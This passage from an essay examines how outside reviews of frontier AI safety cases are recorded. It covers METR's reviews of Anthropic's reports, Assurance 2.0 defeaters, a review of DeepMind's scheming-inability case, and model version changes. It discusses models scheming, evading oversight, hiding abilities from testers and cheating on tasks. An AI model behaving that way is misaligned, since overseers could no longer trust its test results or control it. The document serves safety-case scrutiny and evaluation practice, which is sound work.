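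The 3 March text was a revision that Anthropic shared with METR, and METR expected the company to update the public report with similar content. On the page where it published the reviews, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the February review, which covers the report as METR first received it. On 3 April, three weeks after publication, the page still described the public update as expected. Whether Anthropic made the update is unconfirmed.

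### The automated-research review

METR next reviewed one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company-wide report dated February. In that section, Anthropic considers what could happen if AI models did most research and development (R&D) work. Very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and models with dangerous goals could do enormous harm while running the research.

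Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such work. The company focused on AI research, the field it knows best, and asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests were no longer hard enough to determine this. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, and a score of 0.6 or higher could not rule out that it was as good as an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

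METR began work on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement that included the survey questions. On 25 March METR sent an itemised list of disagreements, which must have resembled an engineering comment sheet, and on 14 April it sent a draft review. It sent Anthropic two finished versions on 27 April and published both on 8 May.

In the updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), four significant issues remain:

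- Anthropic assumes that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but doesn't argue for this explicitly.
- The lowest probability that staff could choose in the survey was "<50%", so their answers are compatible with anything from no risk to an even chance.
- METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work accurately. It bases this on its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.
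- Progress could speed up dramatically before AI automates research completely, for example if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR said it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only that evidence. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

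METR nevertheless rated no issue critical. It explains that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the reply hadn't been good enough. Someone who only checks METR's summary for critical issues could therefore easily conclude that Anthropic had proved its case. A review record would be clearer if the reviewer rated the argument as written and noted separately that they believe the conclusion on other grounds. METR makes both points in its text, but its severity labels combine them.

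### The sixteen survey answers

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and *scaffolding* (the software that lets a model act on its own over many steps). Opus 4.6 met the threshold in an employee's view if the employee considered this more than 50% likely. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

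According to the model's system card, three of the employees had first answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

In its two reviews of the sabotage report, which relies on the same survey, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after the follow-up. It thought Anthropic had somewhat overstated the result, but METR considered it a minor issue. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short, and explained that this person "was clearly answering something different".

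| | Threshold met or likely to be | Less than 50% likely | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Impression given by "none of the participants" | 0 | 16 | 0 |

This person's only recorded answer was positive, though Anthropic could defend its sentence as literally true, since someone who misunderstood the question hadn't expressed a belief about the threshold. In its May review, METR rated the wording a significant issue of adequacy of information. It suggested that Anthropic report 15 answers below 50% after the follow-up and one participant who didn't directly answer.

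One missing answer makes little difference to the result, so it seems odd that METR considered it significant but rated the small sample of 16 only a minor issue. The change from five positive answers to none matters more. Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If five of the 16 misread the question, some of the other 11 might have too, perhaps in the opposite direction. It would have been fairer to ask all 16 the clarified question again, in writing. METR saw summaries of the follow-up messages, but not the messages themselves, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

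The questionnaire may have led people to give lower answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's scheme of safety standards, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an option such as "<1%".

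METR also noticed that the survey asked about "modest" scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic's report left out "modest". An employee who thinks modest improvements wouldn't be enough might still think large ones would be, so the report claimed slightly more than the staff had said. METR rated this a minor issue.

Both wording issues appear only in the original version of METR's review. METR removed them from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and it changed its assessment of how Anthropic presented the evidence from a significant issue to no issues. In effect, METR closed the two comments based on a promised change. The ECSS rules also allow this, but someone then has to follow up the action.

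METR's original review covers the report as of 27 April, when Anthropic hadn't corrected the sentence. On 13 May, five days after publication, METR's (2026) page presenting the reviews still described the corrections as expected. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic published them later. Readers can check section 3.4 of the current Risk Report for the word "modest" and for the participant who didn't answer.

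METR promised to publish a further review if the new public text contained changes that materially affected its opinions. That promise covers a revision that differs from what METR expected, but it doesn't clearly cover the case in which Anthropic changes nothing. The updated review would then still credit Anthropic with a correction it never made.

### The survey comment on an engineering form

Filling in the Carlsbad office's comment form is a good way to test how complete the public record is. The table below shows METR's objection to "none of the participants" entered in the form's fields.

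| Field | Entry | Can an outsider fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Document title | Risk Report: February 2026 | Yes |
| Document number and revision | The text as of 27 April 2026 | Partly. METR gives a date but no revision number. |
| Assigned reviewer | METR | Partly. METR mentions a small team but doesn't name its members. |
| Comments due by | Unknown | No |
| Page | 60 | Yes |
| Paragraph or section | 3.4, the row on the internal model use survey | Yes |
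| Comment | One participant never directly answered the question. Report 15 answers below 50% and one without a direct answer. | Yes |
| Response | Unknown. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction. | No |
| REJ (reject) | Unmarked, because METR dropped the issue in its updated review | Only provisionally, since METR hadn't seen the corrected public text |
| Signature and date, under "Comment Resolution Approved" | Empty | No |

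METR's comment fills in nearly all of the reviewer's half of the form. It is better than many comments on the engineering forms because it quotes the faulty sentence, explains the error and proposes a replacement. The developer's half is blank because Anthropic has not publicly stated its agreement or given the new wording, though it had probably agreed to make a correction, since METR expected one. The signature has to stay empty until someone at METR has compared the published correction with the comment.

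The form also has no good place to record the fact the objection depends on. METR knew about the missing answer only because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence. An outside reader of the Risk Report and the system card would have known about the five positive answers but could not have discovered that one of them had never become negative. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the information that showed Anthropic's sentence was wrong.

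### Whether this amounts to an audit trail

METR's reviews are arguably already a usable audit trail. METR dates its steps, identifies the text it read, and quotes most of the passages it objects to. It kept its reviews of the original texts public and recommended them over the updated reviews, so Anthropic's revisions didn't erase the first objections. Its lists of dropped issues are consistent. An outsider with no special access could check this much in an afternoon, which few of the nuclear files would have allowed.

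The private settlements are also less of a problem than they may seem, because METR reported what Anthropic said on two of the three issues that it marked as resolved by private correspondence in February. One was the low performance on Subversion Strategy. The other concerned tasks that the model could complete only by cheating. METR had wanted to know whether the model reasoned openly about its decision to cheat, and Anthropic replied that it generally did. METR's label is roughly what the EPA's inspectors recommended for informal comments at Carlsbad, and without it there would be no record of any of the three issues.

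The third entry shows the limit of this method. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR wanted an analysis of why. Anthropic shared "some information about the cause", and METR dropped the issue. Readers don't learn what the cause was, so only METR or Anthropic could find out if the explanation was mistaken.

Private correspondence can also reveal errors that remain in the published documents. Anthropic told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR wrote that this slightly reduced its concern about that result but made it slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The issue was still open in the March review.

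An outsider can see every objection for the nine entries that METR dropped in March, but METR reports Anthropic's answer and how the text changed for only one of them, the Subversion Strategy test. For the two entries it dropped in the automated-research review, METR describes only the changes it expected. On this evidence, METR has published a good reviewer's record, but the part of the trail that only Anthropic can supply is mostly missing. The people who call it usable are right that an outsider can find the objections, but an outsider can't use it to check how Anthropic resolved them.

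Anthropic already keeps the kind of record that would help. The system card for Opus 4.6 logs the correction of one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, has a changelog that lists the changes made on 10 April, three days after the date of the report. One of them clarifies that testers had attacked a key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. This substantively corrects the scope of a claim, and any reader can find it, but the changelog doesn't record who noticed the problem or whether anyone had objected.

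METR therefore lists its objections and Anthropic lists its changes, but neither list shows which objection led to which change. To connect them, METR could number each issue when it first sends it, and Anthropic could cite that number in its changelog, with a one-sentence response and the section containing the new text. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report would have needed about two dozen short entries. Anthropic had probably written much of the material already, because it had answered more than two dozen questions from METR during that review.

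## Recording doubts against the claims of a safety case

Numbering METR's objections would help a reader find the sentence that changed after each one, but the reader still couldn't tell whether the change addressed the reason for the objection. A reviewer of a safety case usually doubts something the text describes, whereas a comment tied to a page and paragraph is about the wording.

Suppose a reviewer of the invented report on network intrusion notices that the testers didn't let the model use a network scanner, a common program that lists the machines on a network and possible ways in. Customers will be able to connect one, so she writes on her form that the result on page 12, 5 of 40 tasks, may be too low. The authors add "without a scanner" to the sentence reporting this result. The sentence is now accurate and she could reasonably sign, but nobody knows how well the model does with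 a scanner.

The company's safety case might also use the result from page 12 in a chapter on misuse and again in a chapter on monitoring, which other people review. A crosswalk can list such passages, but only if someone finds them. Alternatively, the company can record which evidence and claims each claim depends on as it builds the argument, so that a reviewer can attach her doubt to the evidence or claim it concerns. METR already does some of this by rating a report's main claims as well as the severity of each issue.

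### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety engineers write a safety case as a diagram of claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Staff will notice an intrusion within a day". *Evidence* is a test result, a record or some other document. An *argument* is the reason why certain evidence or narrower claims are enough to support the claim above them. The decision depends on the top claim, which everything else supports directly or indirectly.

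Mathematicians call such a diagram a *graph* and its items *nodes*. One test result can support several claims, so the graph need not be a tree, but it can't contain a loop, because a claim in the loop would then support itself. Each node has an identifier, so a reviewer can still refer to claim C3 after the text about it has moved to another page.

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI set out a stricter version of this approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) describes claims as precise, "atomic" statements, some of which a safety case's writers may mark as assumptions. Atomic claims also help reviewers, because an objection to a compound claim such as "The model is weak and staff will catch any misuse" could concern either half.

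The method also requires people to look for *defeaters*. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, justify the search by pointing out that the people who check a case are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, shown here with examples from the invented case:

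- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. ("In last month's drill, an intruder did serious damage before the daily check.")
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to think that evidence is unreliable. ("The testers didn't give the model a scanner.")
- An *undercutting* defeater identifies a gap between the evidence and the conclusion. ("The model failed at 35 of 40 tasks, but an attacker needs only one success.")

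A defeater's type affects what would answer it. Repeating the test with a scanner could answer the undermining defeater, but no number of repetitions would answer the undercutting one.

### From an open doubt to a decision

A reviewer raises a defeater by attaching it to a node and giving her reason. Someone then investigates, and the findings may support the doubt or count against it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains the possible outcomes using a safety case about cyber misuse, in which a defeater challenges the evidence for the claim "Incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day".

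The developer can refute the defeater, for example by showing that the reviewer misread the data. It can also change the case by narrowing the claim, adding evidence or making the system safer. In this example, it could replace "all" with a detection rate it can support and check whether the higher-level claims that depend on it still hold. If some doubt remains, the developer can present it as a *residual doubt*, a risk that the decision-maker must accept to deploy the system.

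A completed Assurance 2.0 case includes the defeaters its authors have answered, whereas the waste programmes kept comments in a separate records package. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the case therefore grows during review, because each answer can add claims and evidence.

A diagram with every doubt and reply on it soon becomes unreadable. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the details of each doubt, or defeater, on a separate card. They drew up 16 criteria from 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases. A card records the doubt, the nodes it affects, why it matters, who raised it and their expertise, when and where it applies, and how the developers responded. It also has a version number and a status such as open, mitigated or residual.

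The researchers tried the cards on a drone and on a molecular program, a device that computes with DNA, and left tests with other users to future work. Their drone example shows how easily a link can break when people maintain it by hand. In the paper's text, the doubt concerns claim G1.2, that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards in the air, but the card lists C3.2 as the affected node.

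### One doubt in a five-node safety case

The table below shows a small safety case built on the invented evaluation report. Its arguments appear only as links in the last column, which keeps the case to five nodes.

| Node | Content in version 1 | Supports |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The risk that a customer will use the model to do serious damage to a network is acceptable. | The release decision |
| C2 | The model fails at most attempts to break into a network on its own. | C1 |
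| C3 | Staff who check flagged sessions once a day will stop an intrusion before it does serious damage. | C1 |
| E1 | Evaluation report, draft 5: the model solved 5 of 40 tasks, and the quickest success took 26 hours. | C2 and C3 |
| E2 | Drill: staff found all 20 planted intrusions at the next daily check. | C3 |

The reviewer raises defeater D1 against E1: the testers didn't give the model a scanner, and customers will have one. Until someone settles this, nobody should rely on E1. C2 then has no support, because E1 was its only evidence. C3 still has E2, but that drill shows only that staff find an intrusion at the next check. The evidence that the next check comes soon enough was the 26-hour figure from E1. C1 needs both C2 and C3, so it loses its support too. Nobody has shown that any of the three claims is false, but this one doubt leaves all three without adequate support.

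The testers repeat all 40 tasks with a scanner. The model now solves nine, and the quickest success takes five hours. C2 still holds, since nine of 40 is far below half, but C3 fails because an intruder could finish well before the daily check. The company changes to hourly checks and repeats the drill, and staff find all 20 planted intrusions within two hours. The company then rewrites C3 to match.

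One doubt remains because customers could connect untested tools, and the company can't test them all. The head of deployment accepts this as a residual doubt because the hourly check works the same way whichever tool an intruder uses. The record of D1 needs at least the entries below.

| What to record | Entry for D1 |
|---|---|
| Date and status | Raised on 2 April, closed on 20 April with one residual doubt |
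| What it challenges | E1 in version 1 of the safety case, which cites draft 5 of the report |
| Reason | Customers can connect a scanner, and the testers didn't provide one. |
| Raised by | The reviewer, a specialist in network security |
| Claims that lost support | C2, C3 and C1 |
| Investigation | 40 repeated runs with a scanner: 9 solved, the quickest in five hours. Link to the logs. |
| Decision on C2 | Kept, with the new result as evidence |
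| Decision on C3 | Changed from daily to hourly checks, with a new drill as evidence |
| Decision on C1 | Kept, subject to residual doubt R1 |
| Residual doubt R1 | Untested tools could make the model faster. The head of deployment accepted this on 19 April and gave the reason. |
| Reopen if | Anyone sees the model succeed in under two hours |
| Closure | The reviewer's signature on version 2 of the safety case |

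The record needs a separate decision for each claim because the doubt affected each one differently. If the authors had added "without a scanner" to page 12 and changed nothing else, staff would still be checking once a day.

### The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't capable of causing severe harm through *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to that safety case. Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0, co-authored the review.

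Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, the first author of DeepMind's paper, clarified the intended top claim before the review started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: *stealth* (evading oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic *situational awareness* (knowing relevant facts about itself and its deployment, and using them). The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them. If the first branch is right, showing that the model lacks one of the abilities is enough.

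To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then examined the scope of the case, looked for routes to harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the case didn't justify its conclusion. Two members went through the logic node by node, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. They labelled every defeater with the node it challenged and marked the defeaters on a diagram of DeepMind's argument.

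The published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted itself. Five of them are in the table below.

| Defeater | Doubt | Noted by DeepMind? | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1-1 | The top claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming. | No | Narrow the claim or add arguments for the rest |
| D1.1-1 | A stealthy model without situational awareness could get the information it needs from its prompt. | No | Show that the model lacks both abilities |
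| D1.1.1.3-2 | Economic pressure could lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than people. | Yes | Limit the claim to a setting with specified oversight |
| D1.2.1.1-2 | The stealth tests mainly cover the model alone, without the tools and software around it. | No | Test the deployed system or narrow the claim |
| D1.2.1.2-1 | The model may have hidden its ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. | Yes | None listed |

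The last doubt could also undermine the results on situational awareness, so the reviewers entered it again as D1.2.2.2-1, with a reference to the first entry. Entering it twice is better than leaving it on one page of a comment sheet, but anyone who later closes one entry has to remember the other. The list has no D1.1.2-1 or D1.2.2-1, although it includes later numbers for the same claims. The reviewers may have merged or withdrawn these two, but a reader can't tell.

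### What the reviewers found

DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so Barrett and colleagues used their own definition, based on losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They then looked for exceptions to one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The crash required access to an update channel and a failure of the usual controls, but no stealth.

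This is a good rebutting defeater for the claim as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, but a model could presumably make such a change on purpose and let it look like a mistake. The reviewers' other main example is weaker because the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software error in 2012, which is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

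The reviewers also found that the tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. In nine of the 11 situational-awareness tasks, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use.

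The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They held it to the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was research, and they acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the field. Some of their findings, such as missing "side-warrants" (written justifications for individual steps), are more departures from their preferred notation than reasons to think the model is dangerous.

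The six reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing what DeepMind hadn't published, including an 11-component model of the system and its human overseers. Many of their main concerns had already come up when they first read the paper. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing more work.

Their recommendations would make this quicker. Developers should supply:

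- the decision that the case supports, the exact system and where the company will use it
- the claims, arguments and evidence in a structured form, with known defeaters
- the full test designs, including prompts, tools, the reasons for each threshold, and any measures against a model hiding its ability
- a log of hazards and an analysis of how the system could cause harm
- an estimate of the risk from each residual doubt and the reasons for accepting it
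- the changes that would make the case invalid

Where possible, reviewers should also be able to run the tests themselves. If they can't, they need logs, outputs from the monitoring systems and examples of failures. The reviewers want developers to answer challenges over several rounds. When a safety case supports a release, they want developers to publish it under the organisation's name, so that criticism doesn't fall on individual employees.

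DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply. Barrett and colleagues don't say whether DeepMind commented on their draft, or whether they changed anything as a result. The record has 20 objections, with remedies for 12 of them, but no answers, decisions or revised safety case. It also doesn't show whether DeepMind accepted the ten doubts it had listed itself. DeepMind had called them important and said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed from this that DeepMind considered the risks acceptable, but it had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable.

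The closest thing to an answer is in an appendix on scope, where the reviewers say they understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the top claim broadly, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If DeepMind meant the broad claim, it should resolve D1-1 by adding arguments about other routes to harm rather than by narrowing the wording. But the entry for D1-1 doesn't mention the clarification, so someone who reads only the list of defeaters won't know about it.

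### Defeaters that language models propose

Finding doubts by hand is slow, so researchers have been testing whether language models can help. *CoDefeater* (2024) was an early feasibility study with two safety cases. In late 2025, *LLMs as Judges* noted that people had used models to write safety cases and look for defeaters, but not to automate the review of those cases.

The newest measurements come from Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), who analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. A model wrote the defeaters for two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The experts scored what each defeater identified as the flaw, where in the case it applied, and why it mattered. A score of 0 meant absent or unusable, 1 meant generic, and 2 meant specific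 and reasonable.

One defeater for the collider was its total reliance on a single system for detecting stray particles from the beam. This defeater scored 2 for the flaw and 2 for the location, but only 1 for the reason, which was a general assumption that the system might fail. A defeater for the cruise control was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of its radar and machine-learning system. It scored 2 for the reason but 0 for the location because it didn't refer to a specific claim, so a reviewer would have to find the relevant claim before using the defeater.

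For the reasons, each expert gave a 2 to between 67% and 73% of the defeaters and a 0 to almost none. That sounds encouraging, but the experts often disagreed about which defeaters were the good ones. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance, given how often each person uses each score:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

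Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the cruise control, the experts gave the same score to the reasons in 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Since both gave mostly 2s, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was −0.024. The highest kappa for any part of either system was 0.442, for the locations in the cruise control case. There is therefore no dependable figure for how many defeaters were useful or spurious.

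The researchers then trained a program to grade the defeaters, using those on which the experts had agreed, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a grader assigns a label wrongly or misses cases that deserve it.) The program is more consistent than two people, but it learned from the cases the experts found easy. It also grades how well someone has stated a doubt, not whether the doubt is correct, so a well-written defeater about a component that the car doesn't have might score highly.

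The defeaters come from a 2024 study, so the results are limited evidence of what current models would propose. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Graydon, who found that this kind of work tends to treat hazards and failures as defeaters, when a defeater should identify a flaw in the reasoning. For example, "the sensor may fail" belongs in a hazard analysis, but it becomes a useful defeater if the safety case assumes that the sensor won't fail.

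A model could still help by producing a long list of doubts from which a reviewer picks the serious ones. The record should then give the model and its version, the prompt, the number of proposals, and the name of the person who adopted or rejected each one. Otherwise a developer could generate 200 weak doubts, refute them all and present the total as a sign of thorough review. Gohar and colleagues call this sort of thing "defeater hacking". The term also covers leaving out or misclassifying awkward doubts, and they accept that their cards can't prevent it.

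### Whether anyone can list every doubt

Assurance 2.0 aims at *indefeasible* confidence. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* explains this as being so sure of a justification that no new information would change one's mind or, more realistically, that one can't imagine any information that would. Only an omniscient person could know that no such information (a "defeater") exists, so Rushby treats indefeasibility as a test of whether a belief is justified, not of whether it is true.

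The obvious objection is that the doubts people can think of depend on who they are and how long they spend. DeepMind listed ten doubts about its own case, and six outside reviewers added ten more. At the end of the project, the reviewers reread the notes from their first reading and found four significant points they hadn't developed. One was that DeepMind had treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be partly able to do it. A seventh reviewer would probably have found more doubts. The Nimrod safety case had the same problem, but worse.

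Counting closed doubts can also mislead. Suppose a team has answered 19 of 20 defeaters, and the open one is serious. If the team adds ten easy defeaters and answers them, the proportion closed rises from 95% to 97% (29 of 30), even though the team has made no progress on the serious one.

Defenders of the method can reply that a safety case doesn't have to remove every doubt, as long as someone openly accepts those that remain. Malcolm Gray took much the same view of the open questions about the shaft seals. This seems right for identified doubts, because demanding a complete refutation of each one would mostly encourage authors to leave out the hard ones.

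But openly accepting a doubt requires more than changing its status to "residual". According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby ignore residual doubts when they weigh the evidence, and they don't say how much weight is enough, which leaves the threshold to whoever applies the method. Small doubts can also add up. If a case has 12 residual doubts, each with an independent 2% chance of making the top claim false, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%. Someone who accepted them one at a time, on 12 separate cards, might never notice the combined risk, so the person who approves the release should sign for the whole list together.

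Nobody can sign for a doubt that no one has thought of, but the record can at least show how hard people looked for doubts. It should state who searched, what they knew about the subject, which parts of the case they covered and how long they spent.

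## When the model changes before the review is finished

Even a thorough search for doubts covers only the model the reviewers examined, and the developer may have replaced it before they finish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. METR published its review of the sabotage report 35 days after the release and its review of the automated-research section after 92 days. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.7.

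METR limited the later review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models in a footnote that rules out Mythos Preview but doesn't mention Opus 4.7, which had come out 22 days earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which Opus 4.7 scores 156.3 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.6. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so it is hard to say whether the review covers Opus 4.7.

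Models now change this quickly across the industry. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. METR's quicker review fits into that time, but the slower one took nearly twice as long.

Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change, even one within the margin of error, and the leaders come from several companies. But Anthropic alone releases models at least as often. From 5 February to 9 June 2026 it announced or released six: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They came 25 days apart on average, less than the 29 days METR's quicker review took from start to publication.

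A faster review would have had less evidence, because METR relied partly on the model's record in public use, which no reviewer has on release day.

### Identifying the configuration

A comment and any later test of it have to refer to the same configuration, or the test may not answer the comment. The record should identify:

- the weights, by naming the *checkpoint* (a copy saved at a given point in training) and giving the hash of the file
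- the full system prompt
- the tools and scaffolding, with their versions, and how much reasoning the model could do before answering
- the safeguards that were running, and any that the testers had switched off
- the test code, including time limits and the number of attempts
- the *grader*, which may be a script, a person or another model with its own version and instructions

A name like "Claude Opus 4.6" doesn't specify most of this. Epoch's table lists that model at no fewer than five reasoning settings, from none to maximum, all with the same index score. It also has separate entries for GPT-5.5 Pro before and after release.

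In the invented case, the testers could truthfully report four different results for one model:

| Result | Time limit | Network scanner | Scoring script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | Original | No | Version 1 |
| 5 of 40 | Four times the original for 11 runs | No | Version 1 |
| 9 of 40 | Four times the original for all runs | Yes | Version 1 |
| 7 of 40 | Four times the original for all runs | Yes | Version 2 |

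The weights are the same in every row, and the results of 9 and 7 come from the same runs. Version 1 of the script counted a task as solved whenever the model produced the right password. Version 2 doesn't count two runs in which the model found the password in a file the testers had forgotten to delete. Someone who remembered the 9 and then read "the model solved 7 of 40" might think the company had made the model safer.

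METR had a similar problem when it measured what Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do. It found five runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, but warned that it had used different infrastructure for the two models and hadn't checked for cheating in the same way. Opus 4.6 may well cheat more, but nobody can tell from these counts how much of the difference comes from the model.

Scores also depend on the grader, and Anthropic often has one Claude model grade another. The audit for the Opus 4.6 system card used Opus 4.5 and earlier models as graders, while a later test of a variant that refuses fewer requests used Opus 4.6. A stricter grader could make a variant look worse even if its behaviour was the same. Anthropic names the graders, so readers can at least allow for this.

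The name of that variant is less clear. In the section's introduction, Anthropic calls it a version of Opus 4.5, but the results appear under the heading "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals". The heading is probably right, since Anthropic compares the variant's behaviour with that of the ordinary Opus 4.6, but a checkpoint identifier would have shown which model was tested.

Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's safety case from outside the company, couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails.

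### Carrying comments over to a new model

When a developer replaces a model, it could discard all the closed comments and start the review again, which would waste a lot of sound work. It could also copy the old signatures into the new record, but then reviewers would appear to have approved a system they had never seen. A better approach is to sort the comments by what each closure rested on:

1. List every difference between the old and new configurations.
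2. For each closed comment, note whether the closure rested on wording, on safeguards, on measured behaviour, or on a combination.
3. Mark the closure "still valid", "to be retested" or "void".
4. Ask the original reviewer, or someone with the same expertise, to sign the mark.

A closure based on wording stays valid if the new report includes the corrected text and the text still fits. One based on a safeguard stays valid if the same safeguard covers the new model and would work equally well whatever the model can do. A closure based on measured behaviour needs a new test by default. A closure is "void" when its basis no longer holds, and the comment is then open again.

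Suppose that the company in the invented example brings out a successor in June and also sells it through a cloud provider. Four of the closed comments might look like this:

| Comment on the old model | Why the reviewer accepted the response | Basis | Mark for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The report doesn't define "serious damage". | The authors added a definition. | Wording | Still valid, if the new report includes the definition |
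| 2. In 11 failed runs, the model ran out of time. | The testers repeated the runs with more time. | Measured behaviour | To be retested |
| 3. A daily check for intrusions is too slow. | Staff now check hourly and find intrusions within two hours. The model's quickest success took five hours. | Safeguard and measured behaviour | To be retested |
| 4. A customer could split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps. | A filter reads the whole conversation and blocks such requests. | Safeguard | Void, because the cloud provider doesn't run the filter |

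The testers can settle comments 2 and 3 by repeating the 40 tasks once. The successor solves 14 of them, the quickest in 90 minutes, and no run ends early. The reviewer can therefore close comment 2 again with the new result. But an intruder could now finish before staff notice, so the closure of comment 3 is void, even though the hourly checks haven't changed. Comment 4 doesn't need a test because the list of differences shows that the filter is missing.

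Rejected comments need the same treatment. Suppose the authors had refused to test whether the old model could hide its activity from the monitors, arguing that a model that solved so few tasks was unlikely to manage it. That reason is much weaker for a model that solves 14.

Some open objections carry over unchanged to the new model. METR's complaint about the "<50%" option in Anthropic's staff survey would apply again if a survey about a later model offered the same choices.

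The authors shouldn't assign the marks alone, because they usually want to release the new model and a mark of "still valid" creates no work for them. The reviewer's signature gives some protection against this bias, provided she sees the list of differences as well as the proposed mark.

### Load-bearing claims in Anthropic's reports

Authors can make this sorting easier by stating in advance which changes would undermine their argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 includes a table of 13 *load-bearing claims*, the claims its argument depends on, with at least one example for each of an event that would put it in doubt. Together the claims define the report's *scope of applicability*, meaning the future models and conditions for which the assessment should still hold.

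| Claim, shortened | Example of an event that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every new model in wide use. | It deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use, including inside the company. |
| Its tests would detect a model's ability to deceive the auditors. | With a new method, a model fails a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4.6 did. |
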